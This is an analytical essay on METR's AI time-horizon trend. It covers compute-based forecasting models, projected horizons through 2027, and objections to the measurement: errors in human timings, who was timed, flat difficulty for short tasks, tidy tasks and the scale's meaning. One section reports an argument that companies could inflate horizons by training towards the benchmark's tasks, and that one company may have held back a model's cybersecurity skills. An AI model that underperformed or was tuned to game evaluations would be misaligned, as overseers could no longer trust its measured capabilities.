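Let *Y* be the horizon, *C* the compute spent on training, *E* the compute spent on experiments and *A* the quality of the algorithms. The model has two assumptions:

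$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The first equation means that better algorithms act like more training compute. In the second, experiments improve the algorithms, and a larger *β* makes each further improvement harder to find. When experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms end up growing at *λ*/*β* times its rate. If companies also keep training and experiments at fixed shares of their total research compute, the two equations combine into one:

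$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log (E+C)}{dt}$$

The constant *c* collects the other terms. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles the horizon's doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues' argument requires *c* to be constant. They argue that it is because compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They also checked two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained with the same methods at several sizes. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between model families and benchmarks. The line flattened somewhat at the largest sizes, and they don't treat the result as decisive.

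They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With those projections, models reach a month-long 50% horizon in 2033 instead of 2029, and a month-long 80% horizon seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is greater for longer horizons and higher reliability because models reach them later, so more of the growth has to happen at the slower rate.

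The speed-up doesn't fit this model well. The growth rate of time horizons roughly doubled after 2023, while the paper estimates that OpenAI's compute grew at a nearly constant rate through 2025. So *c* has not been constant, which suggests that reinforcement learning raised the return on each unit of compute. The projected dates also don't fit the current pace. If horizons keep doubling every 110 days from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, models would reach month-long tasks (167 hours) in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. The relationship could still hold with a new, higher value of *c*. Halving compute growth would then lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about seven, returning it to the old trend.

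The model leaves out researchers' work. Whitfill and colleagues state that this omission rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself quickly without more compute. In an appendix they add labour as a second input, so that labour growth can make up for slower compute growth. Cotra's calculation uses the same kind of formula, with AI supplying the labour. The disagreement is therefore about how far extra research work can replace experiments that a company lacks the chips to run.

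### What would separate the shapes

The table projects four possibilities from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours on 1 September 2026.

| What happens next | Horizon on 1 June 2027 | Horizon on 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to seven months | 97 hours | 190 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 400 hours | 150 hours | 280 hours |
| Steady doubling every 110 days | 220 hours | 860 hours |
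| Each doubling 10% shorter, starting at 110 days | 260 hours | 1,850 hours |

A slowdown would show up first. If growth returned to the old pace, the horizon would be less than half of what the steady exponential gives by June 2027, and less than a quarter by the end of the year. METR's intervals usually extend about a factor of two each way, so two or three new record-setting models could show during 2027 whether growth had slowed.

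Superexponential growth is much harder to detect. In June 2027 it would put the horizon only 17% above the steady exponential, a difference much smaller than the error of any single measurement. The difference would reach a factor of two only at the end of 2027. By then METR would need tasks that take people 860 hours or more, and paying one person to attempt one of them would cost at least $43,000 at METR's rate of $50 an hour. If METR estimated the human times instead, an average error of a factor of two for the longest tasks would be as large as the difference it was trying to detect.

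The 80% horizon avoids some of this difficulty because it is usually about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon and should show the same acceleration. Even on the steady path, it would be around 170 hours at the end of 2027.

Results for individual companies could also distinguish between the explanations sooner than industry-wide results. If each company gets one large gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's time horizons should grow at their early 2026 rate or more slowly. If AI research is compounding, doubling times should keep shrinking at both Anthropic and OpenAI, even when neither has made a large change to how it trains its models.

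## Objections to the measurement and whether they affect the trend

Objections to METR's time horizons bear on whether a trend line predicts METR's next measurement and on whether the measurement means what it seems to mean, for example whether a 40-hour horizon amounts to a week of human work. These are separate questions because an error can make the measurement misleading without making the predictions worse, just as a bathroom scale that always reads double still shows whether somebody is gaining weight. Most objections don't affect how well the four-month line has predicted later records, but several change what those records mean, and adding new models to the chart can't settle those.

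### Level, slope and meaning

A steady trend in the horizon *H* has the form

$$\log_2 H(t) = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{D}$$

where *D* is the doubling time. Suppose that a task METR rates at *m* minutes really takes *c* × *m*^*k* minutes. The true horizon then follows

$$\log_2 H_{\text{true}}(t) = \log_2 c + k\log_2 H_0 + \frac{k}{D}\,t$$

The factor *c* raises or lowers every horizon by the same proportion and does not change the doubling time. The exponent *k* changes the doubling time from *D* to *D*/*k*. With *k* = 0.8, the 104 days per doubling between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra would become 130. But the earlier seven-month doubling time would also lengthen, from 213 days to 266, so the new pace would still be about twice the old one. An error can create or hide a speed-up only if it distorts long tasks differently from short ones.

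An objection can also accept every number and dispute what it stands for. The table sorts the main objections by what they affect.

| Objection | Level of the horizons | Slope of the trend | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human times are all too long or too short | Yes, by about a factor of two | No | Little |
| Errors in human times grow with task length | Yes, for strong models | Yes | Little |
| The people METR timed lacked context | Yes, perhaps 5 to 18 times | Possibly, in either direction | Yes |
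| Some tasks and solutions are public | Usually 5–10% | Slightly | Little |
| Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes | Only for models in that range | Mainly before 2025 | Yes |
| The tasks are tidier than real work | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Companies train towards such tasks | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The scale has no equal steps | No | No | Yes |

### Errors in the human times

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that errors in the human times change the doubling time by less than 10% but can shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR estimated errors of about the same size in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. If every human time were wrong by a factor of 2.3, every horizon would be off by 1.2 doublings. The date when models reach a given horizon would then shift by more than eight months at the old pace and by a little over four at the current one. The gaps to the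 two lines would stay the same, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would shift by the same factor.

The absolute length of the horizons depends partly on how human times are calculated. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that averaging successful attempts with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would lengthen human times by about 25%. METR also leaves out failed attempts, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose by 28% and the newest model's by 47%, the growth between them would increase by only 0.2 doublings.

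The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also argues that the published horizons are too short. Because people fail at some tasks too, the post proposes comparing a model's success rate with people's instead of with a fixed 50%. People fail more often at long tasks, so this measure would probably favour the newest models most and make growth look faster. METR is wary of using its human success rates this way, partly because it thinks the people it timed may have had too little incentive to succeed.

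Random errors also matter, because they don't cancel out near the limit of what the test can measure. METR's adjustment for them barely changed 50% horizons for models before Claude Opus 4.5. For Claude Opus 4.6, the adjustment lengthens the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 97 days to 118. With the adjustment, four ways of fitting Opus 4.6's results gave horizons between 6.8 and 7.9 hours, so the choice of curve mattered less than without it.

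Kwa argues that even errors that grow with task length would hardly change the doubling time, because METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings. An error that grew to a factor of three over that range would change the slope by about 12%. The argument is much weaker for the recent trend, because the increase from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is only 5.3 doublings. If METR had the one-hour tasks right but overestimated the 40-hour tasks threefold, the recent doubling time would be 148 days, not 104. That is still much faster than doubling every seven months, but slower than doubling every four.

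Stronger people may have been given the harder tasks, which would make the published trend too shallow. This is the one bias that the public data can't test, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check it. Two possible errors in the long tasks would skew the trend in opposite directions, and nobody has measured both.

### The people METR timed

*Against the METR graph*, a January 2026 essay by Witkin, objects more broadly to the human times. HCAST, the source of most of METR's tasks, recruited 140 people, mainly through METR employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It paid people $50–100 an hour plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on a task earned the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that most people made more money by working slowly.

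These problems probably inflate the level of the measured time horizons. On tasks from METR's own code, the METR engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had timed. If the same ratio held for METR's other tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon of 4.9 hours would correspond to 16 to 59 minutes of work for someone who knew the project. This comparison is extreme because METR designs most of its tasks to need little background knowledge.

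Supporters of the chart usually reply that such errors affect every model equally and so don't change the doubling time. Witkin disputes this because short tasks can't get much shorter, while an expert might finish a long task in far less time. Timing experts would therefore compress the scale and slow the measured growth. As an unfavourable case, suppose experts are 5 times faster on one-hour tasks and 18 times faster on 40-hour tasks, the two ends of METR's range. The growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra would shrink from 5.3 doublings to 3.5, and the doubling time would rise from 104 days to 160.

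Other evidence in Witkin's essay points the other way. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent 25–75% of their time on 5-to-15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If half of a ten-minute task is overhead, the work itself takes five minutes, while a ten-hour task hardly changes. Removing the overhead would therefore add up to one doubling to the measured growth between the models of 2024 and those of 2026. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, a forum discussion, gives arguments in both directions. Two tasks that take newcomers 10 and 20 minutes might differ by more than a factor of two for people who know the project, but newcomers may also pick up enough context during long tasks to speed up.

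Timing different people would change the trend's level, but the evidence doesn't show whether it would make the slope steeper or shallower. Witkin's conclusion that it is "impossible to draw meaningful conclusions" from the benchmark goes further than that evidence. Witkin expected the confidence intervals for the human times to be enormous, but when ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in those times, the intervals for the horizons grew by only 14%. Resampling can't correct for a biased choice of people, however, so that part of the objection still holds.

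### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time humans need for a task makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), using METR's public results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

Two models were compared with a baseline, METR's logistic curve. The baseline uses the same slope for every system, so the systems' curves differ only by ability.

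- Model 1 replaces log₂ *t*, the logarithm of a task's human time, with *f*(log₂ *t*), where *f* is a smooth curve that never falls. All systems share *f*, so it works as a conversion table from human time to difficulty for AI.
- Model 2 also gives each task a difficulty of its own, which can differ from what *f* predicts for its length, and allows tasks in the same family to be similarly hard. It also allows for one system's repeated runs at a task being alike.

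Repeated runs agree far more than METR's method assumes. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system at one task would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%.

Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, and both new models beat the baseline on all twelve. The advantage came mostly from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the three fitted curves are almost the same.

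The curve *f* is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so gaps from the trend in that range correspond to small differences in success rate. GPT-4o, for example, was 0.8 doublings below the 2019–2025 fit. At the curve's usual slope of 0.6, that shortfall corresponds to a success rate about 12 percentage points lower on tasks of the predicted length. If difficulty rose only a quarter as fast in that range, the difference would be 3 points.

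Four of the six record-holders of 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-preview) had horizons inside the flat stretch, so their gaps to the old trend, between −0.8 and +0.1, mean little in human time. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons for some of the systems in the 2-to-15-minute range fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The gaps of o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are more reliable, because both their horizons and the trend's values are above 30 minutes.

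o3's gap is also safe, because its measured horizons and both lines' predictions for its release date are all above an hour. o3's lead of 0.5 to 0.8 doublings over the seven-month line therefore stands, as do the gaps of all later record-holders. The seven-month doubling time hardly depends on the flat stretch either, because the record it describes starts at a few seconds and ends at about an hour. The four-month rate is more exposed, since the fit behind it began with GPT-4o.

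Another result from Nguyen and Fithian weakens the case against the four-month rate. They rescaled the abilities from Model 2 and plotted them next to METR's horizons, and the two series were almost identical. The R² was 0.996, which implies a typical mismatch of about a quarter of a doubling over a record that runs from seconds to many hours. METR's straight-line fit uses a system's results on every task, so it seems to track general ability on the suite better than it tracks the horizon it is supposed to estimate. The fast growth of 2024 is still present on the ability scale, so the flat stretch is a weaker explanation of that year's speed-up than it first appears.

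Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the exponential growth, since their models don't use release dates. They warn that difficulty might have another flat or unusually steep stretch for tasks longer than 30 hours, which a straight-line fit would not reveal. If difficulty hardly rose between 20 and 60 hours, for instance, a very small improvement could move a model's time horizon through that whole range.

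### Tidy tasks and real work

METR itself lists several ways in which its tasks are simpler than real work. A computer scores them, no other people or agents are involved, few tasks limit resources or punish a single mistake, and little in the task environment changes unless the agent changes it. The original paper rated tasks on 16 such factors, and Witkin points out that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

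The objection affects the trend's slope only if models improve more slowly on messy work, and the evidence that they do is a few months of OpenAI's internal data cited by Naam.

Some readers defend the trend by noting that METR found similar growth on other benchmarks. In a comment on Transformer, Witkin replied that those benchmarks share METR's faults, since annotators guessed many of the human completion times, the tasks are just as unrealistic, and companies tune their models for the benchmarks. The reply is fair with respect to messy work, but the other benchmarks are still evidence against the narrower worry that the growth is a quirk of METR's own tasks.

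Witkin also suspected that models had seen many of the answers in training. Of the 35 HCAST task families that Witkin could confirm in the original suite, 11 contained tasks with public solutions, and the tasks in another ten were public. But when METR dropped its public tasks, only Opus 4.6's 50% horizon changed much. Even on private tasks alone, the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon to Opus 4.6's was 122 days, which matches the four-month rate.

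Kwa's note raises the more basic problem that human time doesn't always predict how hard a task is for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track hours of work. Kwa doesn't know why. Nguyen and Fithian cite similarly weak links between human time and AI success for understanding videos and for a broad range of jobs. On METR's software tasks the link is strong overall, so a time horizon is a meaningful summary there but may not be elsewhere.

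The notes also describe limits on how far the measure can be extended. One person can do every task in METR's suite alone, while most projects that take months involve several people. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year job independently or with normal feedback from a manager. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within one or two years, which Kwa acknowledges could bias the selection.

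### Training towards the test

Companies can learn what kinds of tasks METR uses from HCAST's published descriptions. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could raise its model's horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, because few tasks fall in the range that decides the result and many of those are cybersecurity contests.

The essay applies this to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where both trend lines start. The model failed every task in the two-to-four-hour range, but there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. The essay suggests that Anthropic was holding back such skills in early 2025 because they can be misused. If so, the starting point is too low and every later gap is too large. If the lines started at 106 minutes, the top of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval, all the gaps would shrink by 0.8 doublings. GPT-6 Astra would still be 1.9 doublings above the seven-month line,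 but level with the four-month line.

A reader replying to the essay notes that many different curves still give an exponential trend. This addresses the objection to METR's statistics but not the one about training. Companies can train towards METR's tasks without access to them, because they already train on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity for commercial reasons. Kwa concludes that a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to avoid overstating real performance.

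Training on tasks with easily verified answers probably affects the slope, since Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in 2024 on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. This has little effect on predictions of the trend itself as long as companies keep training the same way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who uses the trend to forecast other kinds of work.

### A scale without equal steps

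Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that METR's chart couldn't show how fast AI is improving even if the tasks were realistic and the human times exact. Showing that would require an interval scale, on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but nothing shows that the model is twice as capable.

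Lewis gives an example using METR's March figures, which put the 50% horizon at 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that this may be an unfair example, since Opus 4.6 was above trend and its interval is very wide. But on any exponential curve, the latest few doublings add more than everything before them.

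The alternative is to treat the logarithm of the time horizon as the real scale. Lewis finds that this logarithm rises almost linearly with the raw share of METR's tasks that a model solves, and that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points. The suggested reason is that the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. Lewis cites research on how long people take to answer test questions that fits this pattern. If this is right, steady gains in ability produce exponential growth in time horizons.

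Measuring progress in points on the task suite instead of doublings of the time horizon changes how the trend is described, but not how well it predicted results. At six points per doubling, the seven-month line forecasts a gain of about 10 points a year and the four-month line about 18. The records that beat the seven-month line and followed the four-month line in doublings do the same in points.

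Lewis also gives a reason to doubt the 2024 speed-up. METR's suite combines 66 very short tasks with HCAST's longer ones. A long task is like a series of short steps, so a small improvement on each step greatly raises the chance of completing the whole task. Steady progress would then look slow while models were improving on the short tasks and fast once they reached HCAST. The same problem could affect the Epoch Capabilities Index, because many of the benchmarks added from 2024 onwards test reasoning and separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

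On this argument, the seven-month line may have failed partly because METR fitted it across the join. But the join doesn't easily explain the faster growth that followed. On the January 2026 suite, the horizon doubled every 174 days from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and every 113 days from there to Opus 4.5, and all these models had horizons in the range that HCAST covers. Lewis calls the case for the artefact far from conclusive.

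### What later models can and can't answer

The later records contradict the claim that the chart contains no real signal. From o3 to GPT-6 Astra, the record time horizon grew from two hours to about 40, and every record on the newer suites stayed within 0.8 doublings of a line based on models released by February 2025. Measurements that were mostly noise would not have produced this pattern. The flat stretch doesn't affect the later records, because all of them are above it. The longer tasks of November 2026 also reduce the worry about memorised answers, to the extent that those tasks are new.

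The records don't settle which growth curve METR's data follow. In February, Moss (2026) found in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that four reasonable curves fitted METR's results equally well but gave very different forecasts. More records would narrow the choice of curve. Moss also argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, whereas METR's correction for errors in human times would lengthen them by around 20%. Measuring new models in the same way can't resolve that disagreement, which is about the level of the horizons.

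New records also don't resolve the objections about whom METR timed and how tidy its tasks are, because each record relies on the same human times and the same kind of task. The trend would be just as likely to predict new records accurately if experts needed only four hours for a task METR rates at 40. As horizons lengthen, each estimate also depends more on tasks that few people have finished, so the possible error in the slope grows.

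Other data could settle some of these questions. METR could assign people to tasks at random, which would remove the bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test. It could also time both newcomers and people who know a project on tasks of several lengths, which would show whether the scale compresses as Witkin expects. Companies could report horizons on their own work for several generations of models, choosing tasks the same way each time.

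Lewis raises a different objection, about what people mean by ability, which no measurement can settle. Lewis suggests asking narrower questions, such as how many security incidents AI causes or what customers will pay for a better model, and thinks economic measures are the least bad summary. Economic measures also have gaps. Lewis notes that coding agents changed the way many programmers work without any unusual change in the time-horizon trend.
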